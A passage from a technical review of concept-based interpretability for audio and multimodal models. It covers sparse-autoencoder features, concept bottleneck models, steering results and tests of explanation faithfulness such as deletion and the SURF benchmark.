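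The human evaluation avoids that problem. Experts listened to the best clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names based on raw neurons. These ratings show that the names fit the clips that activate the features most, but they don't show whether the features also respond to other sounds.

Faisal and colleagues also changed features linked to emotion or gender and checked whether the model's answer moved to the intended category. It did in 75% of neutral-to-happy attempts, 68% of sad-to-happy, 61% of female-to-male and 47% of happy-to-angry. They had few angry recordings, which may explain the low happy-to-angry rate.

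### Letting people hear a concept

Singh and colleagues tested feature labels on 80 ordinary listeners, who heard three clips for each feature, chose the label that best described what the clips shared, and rated their confidence. Confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 when the labels came from standard music classifiers and 3.19 when they came from Gemini, a general-purpose model. However, the classifiers have a fixed vocabulary, and some features need words it lacks. The researchers' own labels included familiar ones like "taiko drums" but also "electronic beeps and boops". An editing tool would probably have to play examples of such features alongside their labels.

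When Singh and colleagues turned up features in MusicGen, only 15% to 35% of them, depending on the layer and settings, made the output more like the features' example clips. For the 50 features that worked best, they asked ten listeners which of three versions of a tune matched the feature. The listeners chose the version with the feature turned up 66 times out of 100, where guessing would give about 33.

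Listening also helps when a concept's name is too vague. Bolaños and colleagues trained five classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the classifiers came to rely on the second sound. To expose this, the researchers silenced 100-millisecond pieces of each recording to find which mattered most, captioned those pieces with their six audio models, and kept the concepts on which at least three models agreed.

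The method named the unwanted sound in three of the four cases. In the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it produced only the label "continuous sound", but anyone who played the extracts could recognize the wind. Bolaños and colleagues don't change the classifier, so developers can use the concepts to identify a problem but need another way to fix it.

### Pitch, loudness and timbre

Another approach avoids captions by linking learned features to properties that software can measure. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for networks that compress sound and then rebuild it, which music generators use as a first and last step. Paek, Zang and colleagues trained an SAE on the compressed sound, then trained linear classifiers to predict the original sound's pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE's features. They measured timbre by the spectral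 centroid, the average frequency described earlier.

The classifiers chose the right pitch out of 66 in 75% to 87% of cases. They were less accurate for loudness and timbre, even though each had only 20 levels. Accuracy for loudness was 56% to 63% on the best of the three networks and 17% to 49% on the others. Accuracy for timbre was 17% to 46%.

Paek and colleagues also use the classifiers to edit sounds. To move a sound towards the pitch C5, they add that pitch's classifier weights to the SAE's features and rebuild the audio. This gives an editor one control per named property, although each control changes many features at once. The researchers report that these edits mostly leave the other properties alone, but their evidence is a set of graphs for one recording of a chord. They don't measure how often an edit to pitch also alters loudness or timbre.

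### Accent, age and gender

Neural audio codecs are compression networks that turn sound into discrete codes, and many speech generators work on these codes. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features preserve a speaker's accent. They trained a classifier to separate American from British speakers, first using a codec's own representation and then using the SAE's features. They call a codec more interpretable if the classifier loses less accuracy when it uses the SAE's features. This measures how much accent information the features retain, but not whether people can understand them.

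With very few active features, the F1 score (out of 100) fell by 3 to 9 points for the codec DAC and by 16 to 20 for another codec, EnCodec. The team then withheld part of the information from the classifier. DAC's score fell by only 3 to 5 points when the classifier was given the strengths of the active features but not which ones they were. A rule about accent seems hard to write if the information isn't tied to particular features. That tie was stronger in two codecs trained to imitate speech models. Their scores fell by 7 to 10 points when the classifier was told only which features were active, and by 19 to 39 when it was given only their strengths.

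In a follow-up, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the features and used classifiers to evaluate the rebuilt speech. For each pair of groups, such as young and old speakers, they found the 30 features most associated with each group, then lowered the values of one set and raised those of the other.

Gender was the easiest trait to change. After steering, women's speech was classified as male with all five codecs, but changing men's speech to female worked well with only three. Making older speakers sound younger worked better than making younger speakers sound older. Results for accent varied by codec and direction. Stronger steering sometimes weakened or reversed the effect.

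The study did not test whether steering one trait also changed others, such as whether changing the speaker's gender altered their apparent age. Steering generally made both the words and the sound quality worse, so the SAE had not fully separated the traits from the rest of the speech.

Some side effects of steering may be unavoidable because one audible trait is often part of another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), steering towards an emotion raised the average pitch by 23 Hz. A listener might hear the higher pitch as part of the emotion, but it would be an error to someone who wanted the pitch unchanged.

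### Concept bottlenecks for voices

Few researchers have built concept bottleneck models for audio, and the main examples deal with emotion and health. Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, describe each recording in words before a language model predicts the emotion. The description includes a transcript, the speaker's estimated age and gender, and five acoustic measurements on scales such as "very slow" to "very fast". The table compares the best bottleneck with the same language model given the audio directly. Both were trained on the task. Scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over the emotions.

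| Recordings | Concepts | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D: actors repeating 12 neutral sentences | 45.6 | 78.7 |
| IEMOCAP: acted conversations | 75.0 | 82.7 |
| MELD: television dialogue | 38.5 | 41.1 |

The bottleneck hurts performance most on CREMA-D, where only the voice conveys the emotion. Five summary measurements for a whole recording leave out most of what a listener hears in a voice. On the other two datasets, the transcript makes up for much of the loss.

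Zhang and Hain also deleted one concept at a time while keeping the predictor fixed. When they deleted speech rate, 48% of the "neutral" predictions on CREMA-D became "disgust", since disgusted speech in that collection tends to be slow. On MELD, deleting the volume level barely changed the overall score but turned 7% of the "happy" predictions into "neutral". In this system, a user can correct the description of a recording but can't directly edit the rules linking descriptions to emotions, because those rules are inside a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

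In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) use an audio language model to score voices from 1 to 5 on concepts such as breathiness. A separate classifier then makes the diagnosis. It identified depression with 86.2% accuracy among 116 speakers, compared with 72.5% for a classifier using standard acoustic measurements. For dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, its accuracy was 80%, but among only 15 speakers.

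The concept scores are less convincing. After training on clinicians' ratings of voice quality, the model's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.52 on average. The best depression result used a different list of concepts, such as slow speech and reduced pitch variation, and the paper doesn't compare those scores with human ratings. The classifier also combines 100 decision trees, each up to six levels deep, which is far more than a clinician could check or rewrite.

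In *A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection*, Ghia, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label whether doctors' notes on 385 patients mentioned concepts such as roughness, breathiness or strain. Their bottleneck model predicts nine concepts from the voice and takes five others, including smoking, from the patient. They describe its performance as competitive with an ordinary network's. But the labelling instructions count any concept the doctor didn't mention as absent, so a breathy voice is labelled as not breathy if the doctor didn't note it.

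## Concepts for models that combine images, text and sound

A dog can appear in a model's input as a photograph, as the word "dog" in a caption, or as a recording of barking. If all three raise a single "dog" score, one rule about dogs covers every kind of input. If each kind has its own score, a rule that uses only the image score will miss the barking. But separate scores allow rules that a single score can't express, such as flagging videos in which a dog barks but is never seen.

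### One space, two directions

CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same vector space, called a shared embedding space, so it seems to offer a single score. But its training only pushes each picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, and in practice pictures and phrases end up in separate regions of the space. Researchers call this separation the *modality gap* (a modality is a kind of input, such as images or text).

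If every picture sat at the same offset from its caption, subtracting that offset would close the gap. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found that the mismatch also affects individual concepts. They describe a picture's vector x and its caption's vector y as sums over concepts:

x = Σ zᵢφᵢ and y = Σ zᵢψᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of concept i, φᵢ is its direction in pictures and ψᵢ is its direction in text. A shared "dog" score would require the two directions for "dog" to be the same. The researchers measured the difference with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the directions, so it is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

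Since nobody knows the true directions, the researchers estimated them by training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on pictures and another on captions. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the picture feature and the text feature that best detected it. The average cosine distance between the two features was 0.511, an angle of about 61 degrees.

Some of this distance is noise, because retraining an SAE changes its features. To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs for each modality and compared features that tended to be active together. The distance averaged 0.17 within a modality and 0.56 between pictures and text. It was only 0.27 for pairs in which both features were among the 5% most stable across training runs. The mismatch is therefore probably smaller for the stable features that a rule-writer would want to use.

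One possible cause is that common concepts appear in more training pairs, so training aligns them better than rare ones. Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is any modality gap, at least one concept has different directions in pictures and text. The proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, but real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. This could account for part of the gap.

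### Matching the two sets of features

A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on both images and text tends to learn one "dog" feature for images and another for text, because this reconstructs both more accurately. Some earlier methods added a penalty that encourages the SAE to use one feature for both. The best single direction for that feature lies halfway between the concept's image and text directions. Lee and colleagues show that using it loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's average squared strength, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the image and text directions. If they are 60 degrees apart, the loss is 25%.

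One proposed method keeps separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for images and text and matches their features afterwards. The researchers measured how strongly each image feature's activity correlated with each text feature's across 2.8 million captioned images, then used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This leaves the features' directions unchanged and only gives the two features in each pair the same number.

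One test used the SAE features to find the right caption for a picture. The matched SAEs ranked the right caption first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single SAE and 7.1% for the better of two penalty methods. The matched SAEs did worse at identifying ImageNet pictures with a larger version of CLIP, getting 35.9% right, compared with 38.9% for a single SAE and 45.0% for the same penalty method.

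A more relevant test for writing rules is whether the pairing joins the picture and text features for the same object. It did so for 29 of 65 kinds of object, compared with 16 for a single SAE. Because it failed for the other 36, a rule that relies on the pairing could combine a feature for dogs in photographs with a feature for something else in captions.

### One score trained on both inputs

Moreau and colleagues avoid the matching problem by training a single score for each concept on both inputs at once. Their news classifier, f-CBM, works in three steps:

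1. CLIP turns the photograph and the article's abstract into two vectors, and the model joins them end to end.
2. A concept layer turns the joined vector into 195 scores for concepts such as "athletic performance".
3. A final layer turns the scores into a newspaper section.

The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the list of concepts. The researchers labelled the training data by adding two scores for each concept, one from a larger version of CLIP for the photograph and one from a text model for the abstract.

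The bottleneck model was 98.1% accurate with an ordinary linear final layer and no protection against leakage, compared with 98.5% for an unrestricted CLIP model trained on the same task. But the task was easy, because Moreau and colleagues used only four of the 24 sections in the N24News collection (sports, music, food and technology), and these four have little in common.

f-CBM adds two things to this baseline. One is a training penalty on concept-task leakage, the information about the class that a score carries beyond its label. The usual way of estimating leakage sorts scores into bins, which gives training no gradient to follow, so Moreau and colleagues use a smooth estimate instead. Early in training, "athletic performance" had visibly different scores for food, music and technology articles, though it should matter little for any of them. By a later stage, the scores for the three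 sections had nearly merged.

The other addition replaces the weights in the final layer with curves:

score for section o = sₒ · Σᵢ φᵢ,ₒ(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the score for concept i, φᵢ,ₒ is a learned curve made of straight segments, and sₒ is a scaling factor. The formula has the same form as the models that people edit in GAM Changer, so a person could in principle redraw a curve, though there are 780 of them (195 concepts for each of four sections).

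On the news articles, switching from weights to curves cut the error in the concept scores from 0.220 to 0.107 and reduced task leakage by 30%. This fits Parisini and colleagues' finding that an overly simple final layer encourages leakage. The leakage penalty reduced task leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

The table shows the full results, with the smaller version of CLIP first in each cell and the larger one second. AG News and DBpedia contain only text.

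| | Unrestricted model | f-CBM | Concept error | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N24News | 98.5% / 98.5% | 97.7% / 98.2% | 0.079 / 0.057 | 0.005 / 0.004 | 0.005 / 0.003 |
| Birds | 91.3% / 95.8% | 79.3% / 85.3% | 0.200 / 0.273 | 0.026 / 0.045 | 0.006 / 0.010 |
| AG News | 90.6% / 91.5% | 90.6% / 90.7% | 0.056 / 0.068 | 0.005 / 0.004 | 0.006 / 0.002 |
| DBpedia | 100.0% / 99.3% | 99.2% / 98.9% | 0.069 / 0.041 | 0.003 / 0.007 | 0.002 / 0.003 |

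f-CBM lost little accuracy on the news and text collections but 10 to 12 percentage points on birds, even though it had to distinguish only 15 species. It still beat the other bottleneck models on birds by at least 7 points. Independent training, which fits the final layer to the concept labels, gave the lowest concept error on every dataset but was less accurate.

Moreau and colleagues conclude that f-CBM consistently had the lowest leakage, but their table has exceptions. On the bird dataset with the larger CLIP model, for example, independent training had a task leakage of 0.025, compared with 0.045 for f-CBM. Training f-CBM also directly reduced an estimate of task leakage, so a low value is weaker evidence than it would be if training had not targeted that measure.

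The bird experiment also provides little evidence about combining different sources of information, because the text states many of the concepts that the model has to detect. The dataset has no captions, so the researchers generated descriptions from each bird's labelled attributes.

### What a summed score leaves out

Suppose two articles both score 0.6 for "athletic performance". One has a photograph of a sprinter (0.5) and an abstract about a shoe company's share price (0.1). The other has a photograph of an office (0.1) and an abstract about a sprinter's world record (0.5). An editor may want to classify articles by their abstracts, which would put the first article in the business section. A rule that uses only the summed score can't separate the two articles. More accurate scores wouldn't help, because the labels are also sums.

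The sum may also give one input more influence than intended. CLIP's similarities between pictures and phrases usually fall within a narrow range. If the text model's similarities vary more widely, the abstract will account for most of the differences between articles unless the two sets of similarities are rescaled.

f-CBM's concept layer appears to be linear. If so, each score is the sum of a part calculated from the photograph, a part calculated from the abstract, and a constant. Software could display the parts separately without retraining the model. However, training compared only the total with the label, so the photograph's part might not reflect what the photograph shows. A safer design would label and train two scores per concept, 390 in all, and let people decide how to combine them.

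### Separate scores for pictures and text

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents MM-CBM, a model that measures how well a picture fits a piece of text. It scores the picture and the text separately, using one concept layer for each and the same list of concepts for both. The model sets negative scores to zero and scales each set of scores to length 1. It then multiplies the picture and text scores for each concept and adds up the products. For most of the classification tests, it adds only the five largest.

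For the query "Give me a crane", the text layer scored "cranes" at 0.138 and the picture layer scored it at 0.340 for the chosen picture. Their product, 0.047, was the largest contribution, followed by "construction site" at 0.019. When the query specified the animal, the model chose a picture of a bird. "Lobster" was among the top three reasons because the picture layer scored it at 0.280. A user who sees both scores knows to look for the error in the picture layer.

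MM-CBM classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. A class's text scores then act like the weights in an ordinary bottleneck, so changing one affects every picture. For example, the model sometimes mistook a barber chair for a barbershop because "a customer" had a higher text score for barbershops. Shi and colleagues traced this to the language model that supplied the text labels. Giving both classes the same score for "a customer" corrected five pictures in a sample of 100 but introduced two new errors.

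With five concepts per decision, MM-CBM averaged 71.1% accuracy on four image collections, compared with 68.6% for VLG-CBM, the best earlier method. The 23.28% improvement reported in the abstract is relative to the average of four earlier methods, one of which scored only 18.9%. The table below compares MM-CBM with CLIP. Both models learned from the collection's own pictures in the "trained" columns and had only the class names in the others.

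| | CLIP, trained | MM-CBM, trained | CLIP, names only | MM-CBM, names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.9% | 81.9% | 75.3% | 66.1% |
| Birds | 84.5% | 75.0% | 62.3% | 36.3% |

The large gap on birds without training may arise because MM-CBM used a general list of 15,000 concepts there, which may lack the details that distinguish similar species.

### Keeping or removing the top concepts

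Shi and colleagues tested whether the concepts shown to users determine the model's answers. For each picture, they ranked the concepts by their contribution, then either kept only the top few or removed them. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen concepts that had also contributed positively. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where the unaltered model scored 81.7%.

| Number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
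|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

Three concepts were enough to preserve nearly all of the accuracy, and most of it was lost when they were removed. The results for birds were similar. Randomly chosen concepts also did fairly well because only about ten concepts contribute to a typical prediction, so a random choice often includes important ones.

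These results show that the explanation matches the model, which is partly guaranteed because the model adds up only five products for each class. The concept names could still be wrong, since removing a wrongly named concept would also lower accuracy.

Shi and colleagues also tried to test whether the concepts' names matter. They slightly raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each picture, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. With shuffled labels it was 81.1%, so they conclude that the names matter. However, the object detector that labelled the training pictures searched each one only for concepts on its class's list, the same weakness as in VLG-CBM. If the test labels were made the same way, raising those scores partly revealed the correct class to the model. Shuffling the labels would also remove this information, so the comparison can't rule it out as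 the reason for the higher accuracy.

Replacing the picture scores entirely with yes-or-no labels reduced accuracy to 49.4%, probably in part because the labels omit the strength of each concept and the detector missed some objects. Someone who corrects MM-CBM's scores by hand therefore needs to choose a suitable number, which is harder than deciding whether a concept is present.

### Concepts inside models that write text

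Chatbots that accept pictures usually have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. By the time the model writes a word such as "dog", it has combined information from the picture and the text.

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, looked for concepts at that point. Their method, CoX-LMM, starts with a word such as "dog" and works as follows:

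1. Collect pictures that are relevant to the word, run them through the model and record the activations that represent the word. These form a table Z with one column per picture.
2. Factorise the table as Z ≈ UV. Each column of U is a concept, and V gives the amount of each concept in each picture.
3. Describe each concept with both pictures and words.

For the word "dog", one concept might represent puppies and another might represent dogs on leads. Parekh and colleagues call each concept "multi-modal" because both pictures and words describe it. But each analysis covers only one word, just as some methods factorise only one image class at a time. Parekh and colleagues also say they aim to understand the model's internal representations, not to explain its output. Anyone who wants to know which concepts affected an answer needs a separate measure of importance.

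In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) compared a model's concepts before and after further training and summarised the changes as "shift vectors". They found that adding these vectors to the original model's activations recovers the new concepts without repeating the training. They suggest using the vectors to reduce bias or make answers safer.

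### Reusing names learned from text

Directions learned from text alone can also affect how a model handles pictures. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) took a language model's directions for ideas such as counting and added them to the activations of a multimodal model built on that language model. An accompanying post reports improvements of 15.8% on spatial reasoning tasks and 34.2% on counting tasks.

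*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to avoid naming visual features from scratch. SAEs trained on text already exist for several language models, with a description for each feature. The paper's method, VISTA, trains the connector so that these features also apply to images, and leaves the image encoder and language model unchanged.

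The training loss has two parts. One penalises wrong answers, and the other is the squared error when the text SAE reconstructs the picture's vectors. If features learned from text can reconstruct a picture's vectors accurately, the existing descriptions of those features may also apply to the picture.

To check the descriptions, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features in each layer and asked a language model whether at least one of their descriptions matched something in the picture. With the small language model Gemma 2 2B and the image encoder DINOv2, the extra loss roughly tripled the share of matches. The test is lenient, since two of the three descriptions can be wrong.

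Without the extra loss, the picture's vectors fit the text features only in the last layers of Gemma, and did not fit them in any layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

The image encoder also mattered. In tests with Gemma 2 2B, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the patch that most activated a feature such as "cat" lay within the box people had drawn around the cat. It did 93% of the time with DINOv2, 70% with I-JEPA and only 20% with CLIP. CLIP is trained to summarize the whole picture, so its patches may carry information about objects elsewhere. A rule about one part of a picture would be unreliable with such an encoder.

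Kravets and colleagues also changed the text features at the patches that showed an object, to test whether the model would describe a different object. A language model graded the new descriptions from 0 to 2. When the goal was to replace one object with another, VISTA averaged 1.46, the best earlier method averaged 0.99, and the same edit without the extra training loss averaged 0.06.

Removing objects caused more side effects. In 49 of 100 attempts, the object disappeared from the description but the model invented other details. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there.

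VISTA's success is compatible with the mismatch Lee and colleagues found, because they studied finished CLIP-style models, while VISTA trains the connector until pictures fit the directions used for text. This training slightly reduced performance on general tests for the smallest language model but improved most results for Llama. The resulting descriptions apply only to the model with the new connector, so a company would have to alter its existing chatbot before explaining it this way.

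### Groups of visual concepts

An SAE may produce separate features for "truck" and "jeep" when a person wants a rule about vehicles. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second SAE on the directions learned by the first to group similar features.

They tested the groups on the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-4B by raising or lowering all the features in a group at once. Raising a group made its concept appear in the model's answer 71.0% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the best single feature and 10.6% with no change. Lowering a group removed the concept only 40.1% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best single feature, so someone who lowers the "vehicle" group can't assume that the model will stop mentioning vehicles.

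### Sound and model size

Some systems in the previous section, such as Qwen2-Audio, already combine sound with text. Zhang and Hain's emotion recogniser does too, and it keeps the transcript separate from its description of the voice.

To link a bark to both a photograph and a caption, the matching method would need a third SAE and recordings paired with pictures or captions. Lee and colleagues tested only pictures and text, and Zhao and colleagues leave other modalities to future work. A team using CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, should check whether "dog" has the same direction in sounds and phrases before writing a rule that assumes it does.

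The models in these studies are small. The two versions of CLIP in f-CBM have 110 million and 395 million parameters, VISTA's language models have 2 to 9 billion, and the largest model in the SAE++ study has 13 billion. Developers of the leading closed models in late 2026 generally don't publish parameter counts, but the largest open-weight models had already reached about a trillion parameters in 2025, more than 70 times the size of the largest SAE++ model. Results from these small models may not carry over to much larger ones, since Gemma and Llama behaved differently in VISTA's tests even at similar sizes.

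## Testing whether the explanation reproduces the model

When Shi and colleagues removed the three concepts that contributed most to each of MM-CBM's decisions, the model lost most of its accuracy. Deletion tests like this are a popular way to check whether an explanation matches a model. Another is to predict the model's output from the explanation alone and measure the error. Both require access to the model's internal numbers, so someone who can only send inputs and read the answers has to edit the inputs instead.

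### Deleting the top concepts

*FACE* (2025) describes a deletion test for concepts found by matrix factorisation, where the table U records how much of each concept is in each image.

1. Rank the concepts by the importance that the explanation gives them.
2. Set the top concept to zero in U and rebuild the activations from the rest.
3. Run the remaining layers on the rebuilt activations and measure the accuracy.
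4. Repeat with the top two concepts, the top three, and so on.

The score is roughly the average drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier with three concepts is 90% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 60%, 30% and 10% as the concepts are removed one by one. The drops are 30, 60 and 80 points, an average of about 57. If a second explanation ranks the same concepts in the opposite order, accuracy might fall to 85%, 60% and 10%, an average drop of about 38 points. The first ranking scores higher because it puts the concepts that matter most at the top. An insertion test instead starts with every concept at zero and adds them back in order of importance.

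Kumar and Ahuja found that nearly every method came with its own version of the test. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, CDISCO sets some of the network's weights to zero, and CRAFT sets the concept amounts to zero. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja first object that it is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. Researchers usually set the concept's score to zero, but zero doesn't always mean "absent". In a model with standardised scores, such as the Label-Free CBM, a score of zero for "yellow belly" is the average across the training pictures.

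Other scores may also carry the deleted information. Alshami and colleagues ran deletion tests on several kinds of bottleneck model and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster. On bird photographs, the area was 0.097 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.465 for a concept embedding model, which stayed fairly accurate after losing its top concepts, probably because of leakage.

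A low area can also be misleading. On PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with labelled object parts, a variant called SCBM-G had an area of 0.008. But its area in the insertion test was 0.108, compared with 0.652 for the ordinary bottleneck, so its accuracy was probably low to begin with.

*MANCE* (2026), a study of how to erase concepts, tests whether a concept was fully erased by training a new classifier to detect it in the edited activations. For example, if the erased concept is "yellow belly" and 60% of the birds lack one, always answering "no" is right 60% of the time, so a new classifier that is right 75% of the time shows that some of the information survived. The study also measures damage to other concepts by testing how much harder it becomes to detect a control concept that the edit should have left alone.

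The second objection is that deletion creates unfamiliar inputs. A photograph with a grey patch over the bird's head is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and activations with a concept set to zero may be just as unusual. Accuracy may fall because the input is strange, even if the classifier didn't rely on the head. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features of realistic inputs by changing how it behaved on unrealistic ones.

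*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several remedies. ROAR retrains the model after the deletion so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained model may rely on different features from the original. ROAD instead fills the gap with estimated values. Its developers also found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class, for example when the hole is shaped like a bird. The video paper's own method generates a new input without the deleted content, then compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of things at random.

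Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable and leave them out of their benchmark. But a comparison with random deletions, which Shi and colleagues included, answers part of the second objection. If strange inputs alone caused the drop, deleting random concepts would cause about as large a drop. The comparison is imperfect because top concepts tend to have high scores, so setting them to zero changes the activations more than deleting random concepts does.

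### Predicting the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja presented an alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. SURF leaves the input unchanged and applies the formal definition of faithfulness given earlier, in which a surrogate predicts the model's output from the explanation. The definition allows any surrogate, but a powerful one could work out the right answer from a poor explanation. Kumar and Ahuja therefore want the surrogate to be about as simple as the reasoning a reader would do. They also want it to use every part of the explanation, and they want the comparison with the model's output to cover all the classes.

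Two earlier tests don't meet these requirements. The test published with ICE rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and feeds them to the network's own final layer, so it ignores the importances shown to the reader. The test published with ConceptSHAP also ignores the importances, and it trains an extra network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations.

SURF multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results:

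ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · pᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted raw score for class i, pᵢₖ is the score of concept k in the explanation for that class, and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance. The formula has the same form as the network's final layer, which has a list of weights for each class. Any such list can be written as a direction multiplied by a length. In SURF's terms, the direction is a concept vector and the length is its importance.

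SURF has two error measures, both averaged over the test images:

raw-score error = (1/C) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |πᵢ − π̂ᵢ|

C is the number of classes, yᵢ is the model's raw score, and πᵢ and π̂ᵢ are the probabilities calculated from the model's and the surrogate's raw scores. The probability error is the share of probability assigned to the wrong classes, from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because each has a weakness. Raw scores have no fixed scale, so their errors are hard to compare between models. Probabilities depend mostly on the top class, so a surrogate can match them closely while getting the other raw scores wrong.

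### A worked example

Suppose a model classifies a bird photograph as a goldfinch, a warbler or a sparrow. The explanation gives the photograph a score of 2 for "yellow belly" and 1 for "black crown".

| | Goldfinch | Warbler | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of "yellow belly" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Importance of "black crown" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Raw score from the explanation | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
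| Raw score from the model | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability from the explanation | 45.7% | 37.4% | 16.8% |
| Probability from the model | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

The goldfinch's raw score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Both the explanation and the model rank the goldfinch first, so a test that compares only the top class would show no error. But the raw-score error is (2.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.1, and the probability error is ½ × (0.479 + 0.327 + 0.151) ≈ 0.48.

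This error could mislead an editor. According to the explanation, raising the warbler's weight for "yellow belly" from 0.6 to 0.75 would raise the warbler's score to 1.6 and change the answer. But the goldfinch leads by 3 points in the model, so such a small increase would not change the answer. The 97% agreement between CoExplain's trees and networks also measures only how often their answers match.

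### Testing the tests

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja tried the three tests on explanations they built themselves. They used a ResNet-50 network that sorts pictures into 101 categories. Their perfect explanation used the network's own final-layer weights. They first replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, then replaced the concept vectors as well. The table shows how often the surrogate chose the model's top class, followed by the probability error. For ConceptSHAP, the results are for the original training method.

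| Test | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.000 | 3.3% / 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% / 0.865 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.6% / 0.125 |
| SURF | 100% / 0.000 | 97.5% / 0.862 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

ICE's test gave a perfect score to an explanation with meaningless concept importances, and ConceptSHAP's test scored the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. Only SURF's errors rose at each step from the perfect explanation to the completely random one.

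With random importances, SURF's surrogate still picked the same top class as the model 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were almost as bad as those from the completely random explanation. The top class probably has a much higher concept score than the others, so it usually still ranks first after the scores are multiplied by random numbers. If the random importances were also smaller than the real ones, they would shrink the gaps between classes and spread the probability more evenly.

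### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to evaluate seven methods for finding concepts in a trained network, allowing each method five concepts per output. ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appeared in an earlier section. CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, another way to factorise a table. ConceptSHAP searches for concepts that preserve the network's accuracy. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD combines MCD with a model that cuts pictures into segments.

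The networks classified objects, detected attributes of celebrity faces, or estimated people's ages. A dash means the benchmark has no result, usually because the method didn't fit the task or the network.

| | Objects: probability error | Objects: same top class | Faces: raw-score error | Faces: same attributes | Age: error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 6.77 | 50.7% | 32.6 |
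| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 7.75 | 51.0% | – |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 6.87 | 19.6% | – |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 5.55 | 76.1% | – |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 2.83 | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | – | – | – |
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% | 3.16 | 81.9% | 3.67 |

The SAE had the lowest probability error on objects but still put about a fifth of the probability in the wrong classes. MCD did best on faces. CRAFT's surrogate usually chose the right object, but its probability error of 0.878 was about the same as that of the completely random explanation (0.883). For age, the SAE's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimate differed from people's true ages by 5.14 years.

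Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, and they suggest two reasons. First, most of the methods find the concepts for each class using only pictures of that class, but SURF also applies the concepts for "piano", for example, to pictures of trumpets, where they may give meaningless scores. Second, most of the methods don't aim to reproduce the network's raw scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can do so only by adding a leftover part that nobody can interpret or show to a user.

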